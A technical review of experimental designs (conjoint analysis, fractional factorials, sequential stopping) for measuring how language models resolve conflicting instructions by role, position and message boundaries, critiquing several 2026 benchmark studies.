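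Defenders of the AMCE reply that it measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most election researchers want. They add that the proportion of voters who prefer an attribute can mislead too. Most right-handed voters might prefer a right-handed candidate if nothing else differed, yet handedness would hardly change an election in which candidates differ in many other ways. They also point out that an ordinary conjoint can't estimate that proportion, because each person makes too few choices.

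Both the average effect and its variation matter for instruction conflicts. The average is useful to a company that wants fewer ignored policies overall, while a developer deciding where to put one particular policy needs to know how much the effect varies. Experimenters can largely avoid the practical difficulty by sending every conflict to the model under both roles and publishing the spread of effects next to the average.

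### What else a label suggests

Randomisation ensures that a label's effect comes from the label, but not that it comes from the property the experimenter had in mind. That also requires what Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) called information equivalence, which means that changing one attribute doesn't change what respondents believe about other relevant features of the case. People who read that an imaginary country is a democracy may also picture it as richer or as an ally, so their reluctance to attack it may have little to do with its form of government.

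A model may likewise treat "Source: official style guide" as a sign that the rule is more recent, that other software depends on it, or that the user works for a large company. Any of these could make snake_case the sensible choice, even if the model gives no weight to official status itself. This doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to add the label, since the label will prompt the same inferences in use. But someone who concludes from the label's effect that the model defers to authority could be wrong.

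The experimenter can reduce the problem by stating the other facts in every prompt, for example that both rules date from the same month and that no other software reads the field names. Using several labels for each level also helps. If "official style guide", "approved standard" and "company policy" have very different effects, no single number describes the effect of official framing.

### When the respondent is a model

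Some assumptions of conjoint analysis are doubtful for people but easy to satisfy with a model. If each prompt starts a new conversation and the service doesn't store memories between conversations, earlier choices can't affect later ones. The model doesn't get tired, and the experimenter can ask for thousands of choices instead of the six or eight typical of a survey.

Experimenters can also observe the same model under both conditions, because it can read each version of a conflict without having seen the other. They can change only the role, send both versions many times and estimate the effect for that single conflict. Conjoint studies of people estimate averages across respondents instead, because a person who has seen a pair of candidates can't respond to the same pair with one attribute changed as if it were new.

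A model counts as one respondent however many replies it gives, so adding replies doesn't support conclusions about other models. Survey researchers cluster by respondent to draw conclusions about a population of people. For an experimenter auditing a model, it is usually more useful to generalize to the conflicts the model might meet, which means the experimenter should cluster by scenario.

Repeating a prompt may also add very little. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked eleven models the same questions five times each, at a temperature that allows random variation. Eight of the models chose the same hotel every time a question was repeated. For models like these, nearly all the new information comes from new scenarios. Molitor and colleagues also offer a way to stop collecting data early, which suits audits where each reply costs money.

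### Conjoint audits of hotel and physician recommendations

Researchers have used AMCEs on language models since at least 2023, when *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues) compared how people and models weigh factors such as norm violations and avoidable harm in causal and moral judgments. Two audits from 2026 are closer to a standard conjoint. The models in them chose among descriptions and had only one request to follow, so neither audit concerns instruction conflicts, but both show what the method can find when a model makes the choices.

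Baig and colleagues asked twelve models to recommend one of five imaginary hotels. They randomised each hotel's place in the list, rating, number of reviews, latest review date, price, chain membership and eco-certification, and whether its management answered reviews. Each model received 3,024 sets of hotels, spread over three kinds of traveller and nine wordings of the request.

Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, used nearly the same design for family doctors, with names that suggested a gender and an ethnicity. They tested six small open-weight models and GPT-4o-mini, all much less capable than the best current models. With five options, random choice would select each one 20% of the time. The table gives the main AMCEs in percentage points.

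| Change | Hotels | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | +31.4 |
| Highest price instead of lowest | −30.0 | −20.0 |
| Most reviews instead of fewest | +8.3 | +8.4 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | |
| Answers reviews or feedback | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Female name instead of male | | +2.5 |
| Listed fifth instead of first | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The two audits share two authors and much of their design, so their close agreement on ratings and reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. Effects also differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the hotel audit, list position had little effect on most models, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash the first hotel had an advantage of about 26 points. The effect of eco-certification ranged from 0.2 to 29.9 points across models.

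The mix of requests also affected the estimates. Gillani and Baig expressed each AMCE as a price by dividing it by the effect of a one-dollar change in the fee. The better rating was worth $157 per visit on average, but $366 for a patient new in town and $47 for an uninsured one. The average applies only to an audit in which each kind of patient made a third of the requests.

Asking the models to explain their choices would have missed some of these effects. Their explanations mentioned gender in at most 0.03% of doctor choices and list position in at most 0.7% of hotel choices. Models' explanations of why they followed an instruction may be just as incomplete.

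Both audits included a check on names that bears on information equivalence, and both found effects where none were expected. Hotel names such as "Hotel Arden" made a difference, as did the particular name used to signal a given gender and ethnicity. For physicians, different names within the same group had clearly different effects (p < 0.001), so Gillani and Baig warn that their ethnicity estimates also reflect how familiar the particular names are. Random assignment kept the names from distorting the effects of rating and price, but it could not separate the effect of an ethnicity from the effects of the names used to signal it.

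In the physician audit, Gillani and Baig expected a high rating to count for more when many reviews supported it. A linear regression can show this interaction even if the two attributes add up in log-odds, so they decided in advance to count it as confirmed only if a conditional logit also showed it, with the same sign and statistical significance. The linear interaction was significant, and they report that its sign was the same in the logit.

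The same rule would be useful for claims that the effect of role on a model's replies depends on position, but it is too strict for a developer who only wants to predict how many replies will follow a policy.

### Existing conflict experiments and the four cues

A full conjoint study of instruction conflicts would randomise role, position, phrasing strength and framing in the same set of prompts. The crossed experiments by Laddha and colleagues, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, and Fitch each cover only part of this design.

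Laddha and colleagues vary role and position in their role test, but keep the instructions' wording fixed and use one label for each source. Balp-Straffon and colleagues vary the wording on both sides, so their experiment is the closest to a conjoint. However, their grid leaves out order, and some of their wrappers change strength and framing together. Fitch crosses framing with position, but the conflicts are between documents, so the role never changes.

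Combining the three experiments' results can't fill the gap, because each experiment holds constant at least one cue that another varies, and they use different models and tasks. For example, none of the three designs could show whether strict wording helps a user message more than a system message, but only when the message comes last.

A single experiment could vary role, wording and label together. With two roles, three wordings and three labels, each of the two rules can be presented in 18 ways. Either rule can come first, so one scenario has 18 × 18 × 2 = 648 possible prompts. Drawing ten of these at random for each of 500 scenarios would mean sending 5,000 prompts to each model, far fewer than Balp-Straffon and colleagues sent. That would be enough to estimate the average effects fairly precisely, but not most of the three-way interactions.

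## Smaller designs when the full grid is too large

Each cue added to a crossed design multiplies the number of cells. The table shows how many replies an experimenter would need from one model to vary how one instruction is delivered while the opposing instruction stays fixed.

| What varies | Options | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Role: system, user or tool | 3 | 3 |
| Position: before or after the opposing instruction | 2 | 6 |
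| Wording: mild, firm or strict | 3 | 18 |
| Framing: neutral label, team note or official guide | 3 | 54 |
| Content swap | 2 | 108 |
| Scenarios | 100 | 10,800 |
| Repeated replies | 10 | 108,000 |

Varying the opposing instruction's wording and framing as well would multiply the total by nine, to 972,000. The total grows even faster when more than two instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues include some conflicts with five sources, which can appear in 120 orders.

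Because precision depends mostly on the number of scenarios, it is usually better to keep them all and send each one in fewer cells.

### Running half of the cells

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the cells. In the eight-cell example, one such subset is the four cells whose three −1 or +1 codes multiply to +1.

| Role | Position | Wording | Role × position | Share following the target |
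|---|---|---|---|---|
| System (+1) | Last (+1) | Strong (+1) | +1 | 0.90 |
| System (+1) | First (−1) | Plain (−1) | −1 | 0.30 |
| User (−1) | Last (+1) | Plain (−1) | −1 | 0.50 |
| User (−1) | First (−1) | Strong (+1) | +1 | 0.50 |

Each level appears twice, and the estimates for role (0.10) and position (0.30) are correct. But the estimate for wording is (0.90 + 0.50)/2 − (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30, three times the true effect of 0.10.

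The wording column is identical to the role × position column, so the design can't separate their effects. The estimate for wording is 0.30, the sum of its main effect (0.10) and the role × position interaction (0.20 as a half-difference). Role and position are also aliased with interactions, but those interactions are zero in this example.

The estimated wording effect in the four omitted cells is −0.10, because the interaction has the opposite sign there. An experimenter who runs both halves can average the two estimates to get the true wording effect, and halve the difference between them to get the interaction.

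The experimenter can also run a random half of the scenarios in one set of four cells and the other half in the other set. Each scenario then needs four prompts instead of eight, and the experimenter can still estimate every main effect and two-way interaction. Only the three-way interaction can't be estimated, because it can't be distinguished from a difference between the two groups of scenarios.

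A one-at-a-time audit of three cues also uses four cells, but the half-fraction needs half as many replies for the same precision because every estimate uses all four cells. However, no two prompts in the half-fraction differ in only one cue, so it can't measure any simple effect directly.

### Resolution

Statisticians grade fractions by resolution, written in Roman numerals. For two-level designs like these, resolution is the number of factors in the shortest product that stays constant across the chosen cells. In the half above, the product role × position × wording is constant, so the design has resolution III.

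| Two-level cues | Cells in full design | Cells in fraction | Resolution | What the fraction can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | III | Main effects from two-way interactions |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | IV | Some two-way interactions from each other |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | V | Two-way from three-way interactions |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | IV | Some two-way interactions from each other |

With four cues, the eight-cell fraction can't separate the role-by-position interaction from the wording-by-framing interaction. An auditor who wants to separate them can run all 16 cells. Sixteen cells are also enough for five cues, so the auditor could vary whether the task comes before or after the two instructions as well.

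*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses this five-factor design to study changes in how small language models are built and trained. It covers 16 of the 32 configurations, with two training runs each. It warns that a small measured effect could come from two large effects with opposite signs that mostly cancel. In the eight-cell example, an interaction of −0.10 instead of +0.20 would have made the wording effect appear to be zero.

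The 16 configurations did not include the one with every change switched off. The chosen fraction can also leave out the layout actually in use, so an auditor should check for that layout and add it if it is missing.

### How far to trust the assumption

*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) describes the usual approach of choosing a fraction that aliases main effects only with higher-order interactions. The justification is effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects are important.

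Some evidence supports this assumption for language models. *ProxySPEX* (2025) masks parts of a model's input and measures how the output changes. It finds that when an interaction among many parts is important, interactions among smaller subsets of those parts usually are too. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced a model's output across all masked versions of an input.

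Both results concern masking text, which may differ from changing its role or position. A small percentage of interactions can also still be many, because ten maskable parts have 1,024 possible combinations, and 3% of those is about 31.

Sparsity also doesn't help when an estimate is aliased with one of the few large effects. In the eight-cell example, only one of the four interactions is nonzero, but it tripled the estimated wording effect.

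The direction of the error is hard to predict. *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications* (Li, 2006) analysed 113 data sets from published factorial experiments and found that most of the active two-way interactions were synergistic, meaning that when two factors each raised the response, their interaction raised it further. In the coding-prompt experiment described earlier, by contrast, combining prompt features mostly gave GPT-4o-mini a smaller gain than the sum of their separate gains.

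For instruction conflicts, the interaction between role and position is probably the most important one to keep separate from the main effects. Chat templates link the two cues, so a model may well learn them jointly. A resolution III design is therefore a poor choice unless the auditor plans to run the remaining cells later.

### Choosing cells at random or by computer

Drawing cells at random, as in a conjoint study, avoids permanent aliases, but the cues can still be correlated by chance. With n prompts, the typical correlation between two randomly drawn two-level cues is about 1/√n, which is 0.25 for 16 prompts and 0.014 for 5,000. A planned fraction is therefore much better than random sampling for 16 prompts. With thousands of prompts the difference nearly disappears, and random sampling lets the experimenter examine interactions nobody had anticipated.

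Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, compared a planned design with a random one in a simulation. The random design's mean squared error for the effects of interest was about three times as large (0.0257 against 0.0080). This overstates the loss of precision from sampling prompts at random. The planned design used only the two extreme values of each factor under study, while the random one drew values anywhere between them, which by itself cuts the information to about a third. An auditor who chooses between "system" and "user" at random avoids this loss because there are no values in between.

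Cues with more than two levels are harder to fit into a standard fraction. *Emotional expression in music*, a study of how listeners judge emotion, had seven factors with two to six levels each, for 14,400 combinations. The researchers used a D-optimal design, in which a computer searches for the subset of cells that makes the estimates as precise as possible overall. The same approach works when a chat template forbids some cells, because the experimenter can exclude them before the search.

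Some experiments also need every prompt to contain the same number of optional phrases, for example to keep prompt length steady. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) shows that ordinary full and fractional designs don't apply under this constraint, and proposes designs that balance how often each phrase and each pair of phrases appears. With six phrases and three per prompt, ten prompts can include every phrase five times and every pair twice. Adding one phrase always means removing another, so the experiment can compare phrases but can't measure the effect of a phrase on its own.

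### Stopping early

An auditor can also collect fewer replies by stopping once the answer is clear, but ordinary p-values aren't valid for this because repeated checks produce too many false positives. Molitor and colleagues simulated a conjoint with no real effects and checked one effect after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The p-value fell below 0.05 at some point in about 35% of the simulations.

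Their solution uses e-values. An e-value is like the current value of a one-dollar bet against the claim that there is no effect, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. A gambler at fair odds who can't go into debt has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty, however long the game lasts. An auditor can therefore check as often as they like and stop when the e-value reaches 20, while keeping the false-positive rate at about 5% or less. For a single effect, the formula is:

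E = √(λ / (λ + G)) × [(1 + t² / (G − 1)) / (1 + λt² / ((λ + G)(G − 1)))]^(G/2)

G is the number of independent units so far (respondents in a survey, scenarios in an audit), and t is the estimate divided by its clustered standard error. The auditor fixes λ in advance to set the sample size at which the test is most sensitive. If that size is 500 scenarios, an estimate after 500 scenarios must be about three standard errors from zero to be significant, compared with two for an ordinary test.

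The stricter threshold matters most for weak effects. In a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers, ordinary confidence intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 AMCEs, while intervals that allow for repeated checking excluded it for 20. In another simulation by Molitor and colleagues, early stopping saved more than 20% of the planned sample on average when the true effect was 25% larger than planned, and 65% to 80% when it was two to three times the planned size.

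An auditor of instruction conflicts should add new scenarios in random order. The stopping rule should also cover the interactions of interest, because an auditor who stops as soon as role has a significant main effect may know little about whether that effect depends on position. The auditor can instead continue until the interval for the interaction is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero.

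Yu and colleagues developed a test for stopping an experiment early when effects are too small to matter. They tried it on a DeepSeek model and a single proof exercise, crossing four prompt features in 16 cells with eight replies each. They focused on two features: whether a sentence giving the model a persona came before or after the problem, and whether the prompt included formulas. The outcome was a proof score out of six, minus one point per thousand tokens. The test stopped after 64 of the 128 replies, when the results indicated that the combined effect of the two features was below a threshold of 0.5.

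Yu and colleagues describe that threshold as about half a point, the smallest effect a manager would care about. But it applies to coefficients under −1 and +1 coding, which are half the full effects, so the threshold is looser than that, about one point in full effect. For example, the coefficient for formulas in the full data was 0.283, so including them raised the outcome by about 0.57 points.

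### An experiment on coding-agent configuration files

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, used a reduced design to test Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent reads a configuration file of standing instructions at the start of each session. One instruction told it to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never added this comment in sessions without a configuration file.

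McMillan varied four factors: the file's size (four levels), the instruction's position in it (five), the number of configuration files, or "architecture" (three), and whether a second file contradicted the instruction by forbidding comments inside functions (two). These make 120 cells, but 20 are impossible because they combine a single file with a contradiction in a second file.

The experiment covered 24 conditions. One had no configuration file. Eleven centred on a reference cell (a single 250-line file with the instruction at the top and no contradiction) and mostly changed one factor at a time. The other twelve belonged to three blocks, each of which crossed two factors. Every condition had 50 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten for each of five coding tasks. Further sessions on a second codebase and with two other models brought the total to 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions.

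McMillan calls this a fractional factorial design, but it lacks the balance of the fractions described above. The results for size, position and architecture are simple effects at the reference cell.

| Factor | Functions with the comment | p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% | 0.16 | 0.096 |
| Position: five places, top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% | 0.83 | |
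| Architecture: one file, two files, nested files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% | 0.19 | |
| Contradiction: absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% | 0.76 | 0.053 |

No factor had a detectable effect after correction for multiple tests. The three interactions McMillan tested also had no detectable effect: size by position (p = 0.81), size by architecture (p = 0.67) and contradiction by position (p = 0.13).

A Bayes factor below 1 means the data are more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. Here, the data favour no effect by about 10 to 1 for size and 19 to 1 for the contradiction. The Bayes factor for size tests only a straight-line trend, so it is weak evidence against a peak at medium sizes.

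Position and architecture have no such support. McMillan writes that the design rules out effects above about 6 percentage points for these factors, but 6 points is the margin of error. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the instruction at the bottom than at the top, so the interval runs from roughly −12 to 0 and includes effects larger than 6 points. The margin also matches the formula for independent functions. Each session produced about ten functions, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

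Other differences were much bigger. Compliance ranged from 45.1% to 84.4% across the five tasks. The odds that a function carried the comment also fell by an average of 5.6% with each further function in a session. However, McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline.

The design could not show whether a contradiction matters more in a long file, because every contradiction condition used 250 lines. It also could not show whether a contradiction matters more with nested files or estimate any three-way interaction, and it did not vary role or wording. The data do include the cells needed to test whether architecture (one or two files) interacts with the instruction's position (top, middle or bottom), but McMillan did not report that test. McMillan also writes that no condition combined a contradiction with the instruction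 at the top, but the paper's table of conditions lists one.

A crossed design could have covered all the interactions among the four factors with the same 1,150 Sonnet sessions that had a configuration file. Suppose each factor had two levels: 100 or 500 lines, top or bottom, two files or nested files, and contradiction or none. The 16 cells would have about 72 sessions each. Every main effect would compare 575 sessions with 575, instead of 50 with 50 as in most of McMillan's comparisons, which would cut the standard errors by about 70%. This design would drop the single-file condition and the three middle positions.

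## Measured effects of role, position and message boundaries

McMillan delivered every instruction through configuration files, so the experiment couldn't compare roles. WhoWins, a benchmark that Laddha and colleagues released in October 2026, is the largest experiment to cross role with position. It covers 1,080 scenarios, 14 open-weight models and 1,887,356 scored replies.

### Scenarios, sources and models

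Each scenario has a task and a set of conflicting instructions that no single reply can follow together. Four kinds of task have 240 scenarios each, with five competing instructions per scenario. The instructions in these four kinds conflict over which tool to call first, where to write a file, how to format an answer, or in which order to run three steps. In the other 120 scenarios, they conflict over whether to carry out or decline a restricted action. In one tool scenario, the task is to produce a coverage report for a billing library, and each instruction names a different measuring tool. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the scenarios one at a time, and Laddha and colleagues reviewed every batch.

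The instructions come from five sources.

| Source | Role | Label above the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | System | "Operator policy for this deployment." |
| Repository configuration | System | "Repository configuration for this workspace." |
| User | User | None |
| Tool result | Tool | "Returned by the config_read tool." |
| Saved note | User | "Your saved note from an earlier session." |

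On gpt-oss, the first two sources use the developer role, which does the job of the system role in the other models.

Laddha and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen 3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), seven of Qwen 3.5 (0.8 to 122 billion) and the two gpt-oss models (about 20 and 120 billion). They ran each Qwen model with and without thinking (writing out reasoning before the answer). The gpt-oss models always reason, so there are 26 settings. The study did not include hosted models such as Claude and Gemini. Percentages from this study are shares of decided replies unless stated otherwise.

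### The operator test

The operator test is a 2×2 design that crosses role (a real system message or the same labelled text in a user message) with position (first or last). An instruction from the operator or the repository configuration conflicts with one from the user, a tool result or a saved note. The table shows how often the model followed the operator's instruction in four of the 26 settings.

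| Setting | System role, first | User role, first | System role, last | User role, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 9.9% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | 22.2% | 29.0% | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9% | 67.9% | 87.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, thinking on | 42.3% | 47.1% | Not possible | 60.1% |

In all 24 Qwen settings, the models followed the operator's instruction over the conflicting one less often when it was in the first position in a real system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 4.7 to 38.1 percentage points. Moving a policy into the system prompt to protect it would have made these models less likely to follow it.

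The effect of role depends on position, though. The next table gives the simple effect of the system role at each position and the difference between these effects, which is the role-by-position interaction. The simple effects are calculated from paired comparisons within scenarios, so they differ slightly from the gaps in the table above.

| Setting | System role's effect, first | System role's effect, last | Interaction |
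|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | −26.5 | −17.4 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking on | −6.9 | +2.7 | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +4.5 | +32.9 | 28.4 |

Twelve settings, ten for Qwen 3 and two for gpt-oss, accept all four layouts. In eleven of them the interaction is positive, between about 7 and 29 points, so the system role does better relative to labelled text when it comes last. The exception is Qwen3-14B with thinking off, where the system role does about 17 points worse than labelled text in either position. Laddha and colleagues don't report intervals for the interaction, but in the three settings above, the 95% intervals for the two simple effects don't overlap.

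Qwen3-4B with thinking on shows a weaker version of the pattern in the invented eight-cell example. The system role hurts an instruction that comes first and slightly helps one that comes last, and the intervals for both effects exclude zero. On gpt-oss-120b, the effect of position changes sign instead. Moving the developer message from first to last raises its share by about 12 points, while moving the labelled user text the same way lowers its share by about 14. No order-preserving change of scale could remove either interaction.

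Both gpt-oss models followed a developer message sent last about 88% of the time, compared with 54% and 63% for the same text in a user message. Role clearly affects which instruction these models follow, but an audit that tested only the usual layout, with the developer message first, would have measured an effect of 1 to 4 points.

Without a late system message condition for Qwen 3.5, the interaction between role and position cannot be estimated. The remaining conditions still show how position affects whether the model follows labelled user text, and the direction of this effect can change within one model. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-122B followed the labelled text 65.0% of the time when it came first and 46.6% when it came last. With thinking on, the figures were 47.1% and 60.1%. Laddha and colleagues used different sampling settings for the two modes, so thinking may not be the only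 cause of the change.

### The effect of role depends on the task

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table shows the effect of the system role, in percentage points, when the operator's instruction comes first.

| Task | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and file writing | −48.8 to −6.4 | −29.6 to −8.7 | −11.0 | −14.2 |
| Step order and refusal | −29.3 to −0.4 | −26.7 to −0.1 | +19.3 | +25.5 |
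| Output format | −4.0 to +2.7 | −4.3 to +12.8 | +11.3 | +13.9 |
| All tasks | −38.1 to −5.1 | −25.1 to −4.7 | +1.3 | +4.5 |

In tool and file-writing tasks, the system role lowered the operator's share in all 26 settings, and every 95% interval for the change was below zero. The decision to analyse these tasks separately came from a search through half of the scenarios, but the drop appeared again in all 26 settings in the other half, so the search is unlikely to have produced it.

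The near-zero averages for gpt-oss come from large effects that mostly cancel. On gpt-oss-120b, the system role's effect is about 40 points higher in ordering and refusal tasks than in tool and file-writing tasks. The overall figure of +4.5 therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks, 44% of which involve calling a tool or writing a file. For a coding agent that spends nearly all its time on such tasks, −14 would be a better estimate of the system role's effect.

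The results for output format are less certain than the rest. None of the 26 settings shows a clear loss, but for Qwen3-0.6B with thinking off the interval runs from −12 to +13 points. This rules out a loss close to the 49 points seen in the same model's tool and file-writing tasks, but not a moderate effect.

### The tool list as a rival explanation

The position of the tool list could explain some of the loss, since a real system message at the start sits beside the list and the labelled user text comes after it. Consistent with this, the loss is absent on format tasks, which need no tools.

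Two other results suggest that the tool list can't explain everything. Ordering and refusal tasks also come with tool definitions, yet the developer role helps gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points in those tasks. On Qwen 3, the template keeps the tool list in a system turn at the start, so a system message sent last is no longer beside it. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B still followed that late system message about 17 points less often than the labelled text. The Qwen figures combine all the tasks, so they don't show the effect on tool calls alone.

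A direct test would be to add an unused tool to every format prompt and see whether the loss appears. In a third of the format scenarios in the operator test, the opposing instruction comes from a tool result, so the prompt already includes a definition of the tool that returned it. Comparing the effect of role in those scenarios with its effect in the others would be a weak first check, because the opposing source differs too.

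### One message or two

The boundary test covers 270 scenarios. It sends a user's instruction and a saved note either inside the task's message or as separate messages before it. The table shows how often the model followed the first instruction.

| Family | Same message | Separate messages | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72.4% to 90.3% | 25.0% to 48.5% | 34.7 to 59.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 79.6% to 94.7% | 23.0% to 62.7% | 22.9 to 60.7 |
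| gpt-oss | 75.1% to 76.3% | 53.2% to 53.4% | 20.0 to 20.2 |

When both instructions were in one message, the first won most of the time in every setting. Splitting them into separate messages lowered its win rate by 20 to 61 percentage points, and the later instruction then won more than half of the time in 16 of the 26 settings. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B followed the first instruction in 84.6% of replies when the two shared a message and in 25.7% when they were split, although the wording, roles and order were the same. Whether such a model favours earlier or later instructions therefore depends on where the message boundaries fall. A benchmark that puts both instructions in one message will show a strong preference for the first, which may reverse in a conversation.

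One possible reason is that a second message looks like an update, while two lines in one message look like parts of the same request. OpenAI's Model Spec treats later messages of equal authority as updates, but the order of messages had almost no effect on its gpt-oss models. A saved note is also an odd update, since its label places it in an earlier session.

The test doesn't isolate the boundary between the two instructions, because putting them in the task's message also removes the boundary between the instructions and the task. Either change could matter. The first instruction has an advantage even when the task is in a separate message. In another of the study's experiments, the operator's and the repository's instructions shared a system message, the task came in a user message, and the second instruction won only 10.8% to 36.2% of the time. An experimenter could separate the effects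 of the two boundaries by sending both instructions in one user message and the task in the next.

The task's position also matters. Laddha and colleagues compared pairs of instructions from users, tool results and saved notes, each in its own message. On Qwen3-14B with thinking off, the later instruction won 96.1% of the time when it came after the task and 74.8% when both instructions came before it. Across the Qwen 3 settings, placing both before the task lowered how often the later instruction won by 17 to 29 points. It still won more than half the time, so coming after the task explains only part of its advantage. On gpt-oss the drop was 6 to 11 points, and the intervals included zero.

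### How the model families differ

In the same experiment, the three families responded differently to the usual layout, in which the operator's instruction comes first in a system message and a competing instruction follows.

| Family | Later instruction wins (user, tool result or note) | Operator's instruction wins from first place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69.4% to 89.1% | 6.1% to 17.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59.8% to 80.5% | 11.7% to 41.5% |
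| gpt-oss | 51.4% to 57.9% | 62.9% and 75.7% |

On Qwen 3, in pairs without the operator, the earlier instruction won between 11% and 31% of the time, depending on the setting. The operator's instruction also came first, but it won less often than those earlier instructions in every setting. On gpt-oss, the operator's instruction won more often than other early instructions.

The gpt-oss advantage shrinks when every usable reply is counted, including those in which the model took no action. On that count, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator in 51.0% of replies, still well above Qwen3.5-122B at about 30%. But gpt-oss-20b fell to 34.6%, slightly below Qwen3.5-27B with thinking off.

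OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy, which plausibly explains the difference. The comparison can't confirm this, because the families also differ in chat format, Qwen 3 ran on older serving software, and there are only two gpt-oss models. Training one model with and without the hierarchy, then testing both versions on the same four layouts, would be a cleaner comparison.

A system message doesn't always win when it comes last. Moving it from first to last raised its share by 20 to 48 points on Qwen 3, but it won a clear majority in only three of the ten settings. *IHDec* (2026), which proposes a way to strengthen higher-ranked messages while a model generates its reply, measures how much each role's text shifts the model's prediction of the first word of its reply. When the model violated the hierarchy, the lower-ranked roles still had more influence, even with the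 system prompt at the end of the input.

That is evidence that recency is not the only cause of such failures. The choice of cases limits this evidence, because text that wins a conflict will usually have had more influence, whatever the reason. Comparing failure rates before and after the move would be more informative.

### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon and colleagues measure the effect of the system role with a single number, the System Authority Delta. Their 41 conflicts concern language, format and style, such as replying in English or in Spanish. The delta uses only the plainest wording of each instruction:

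System Authority Delta = S − U₁

S is the share of replies that follow the system message instead of the user, and U₁ is the share that follow the first instruction when both instructions are in one user message. The difference S − U₁ is supposed to show how much authority the system role adds, with a negative value meaning that it takes authority away.

| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
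| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues call the top three models "hierarchy" models, the middle two "no-effect" models and the bottom three "anti-hierarchy" models. The boundary test casts doubt on the last two names, because the delta combines the effect of role with the effect of splitting one message into two. Let U₂ be the share that follow the first instruction when the two arrive as separate user messages. Then:

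S − U₁ = (S − U₂) + (U₂ − U₁)

The first bracket is the effect of role, and the second is the effect of splitting the instructions across two messages. Suppose a model ignores roles and follows the first instruction 85% of the time when both instructions are in one message and 45% of the time when they are in two. The system message comes first, so the model also follows it 45% of the time. The delta is 0.45 − 0.85 = −0.40, and the model would count as strongly anti-hierarchy even though role has no effect on it.

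In the 26 settings that Laddha and colleagues tested, the second bracket ranged from −0.20 to −0.61, so a model that didn't respond to role would have had a delta in that range. The deltas for the two Llama models fall inside it, and the delta for Qwen2.5-7B is closer to zero than −0.20. All three models could be unaffected by the system role, or even somewhat biased towards it. Laddha and colleagues didn't test these three models, so the size of the split's effect on them is unknown.

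The two "no-effect" models may show no effect for different reasons. Gemma 3's template has no separate system role, so both bracketed terms should be close to zero, which is consistent with its delta of +0.02. Gemma 4 E2B's delta of −0.03 could instead come from a positive role effect and a negative split effect that nearly cancel.

The split can't fully explain the differences between models unless its effect varies more than it did in the boundary test. Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B are 0.74 apart, while the effect of the split varied by only 0.41 across the 26 settings. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in how the models treat the system role. The smaller gaps, such as the one between Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, could come from either the split or the treatment of the system role.

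Subtracting the boundary effect is not a safe way to correct the deltas, as the results for gpt-oss-20b, the only model in both studies, show. Its delta is +0.20, and splitting the message puts the first instruction at a 0.20 disadvantage, so the subtraction would give a role effect of +0.40. The operator test measured the role effect directly and found +0.11 in format tasks, which most closely match the 41 conflicts.

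Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The operator test keeps the label "Operator policy for this deployment" in both versions, so the label may supply some of the authority attributed to the role in the delta. In the 41 conflicts, the user's instruction is in the same message as the task, while the boundary test puts them in separate messages. S also counts refusals and mixed replies against the system message, while the operator test excludes them. The remedy is to run the two-message control on the same conflicts, with the task in the second message.

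Balp-Straffon and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts across all their wordings. A linear classifier using the activations just before the reply predicted which message the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each outcome). A classifier given only the conflict, the wording and which rule was in the system message reached 80%. In a test on four conflicts, adding a fixed vector to the activations raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%, so the model's preference for the user can be changed without retraining. But the classifier learned to predict the outcome, so its accuracy can't show whether role, position or the message split produced that outcome.

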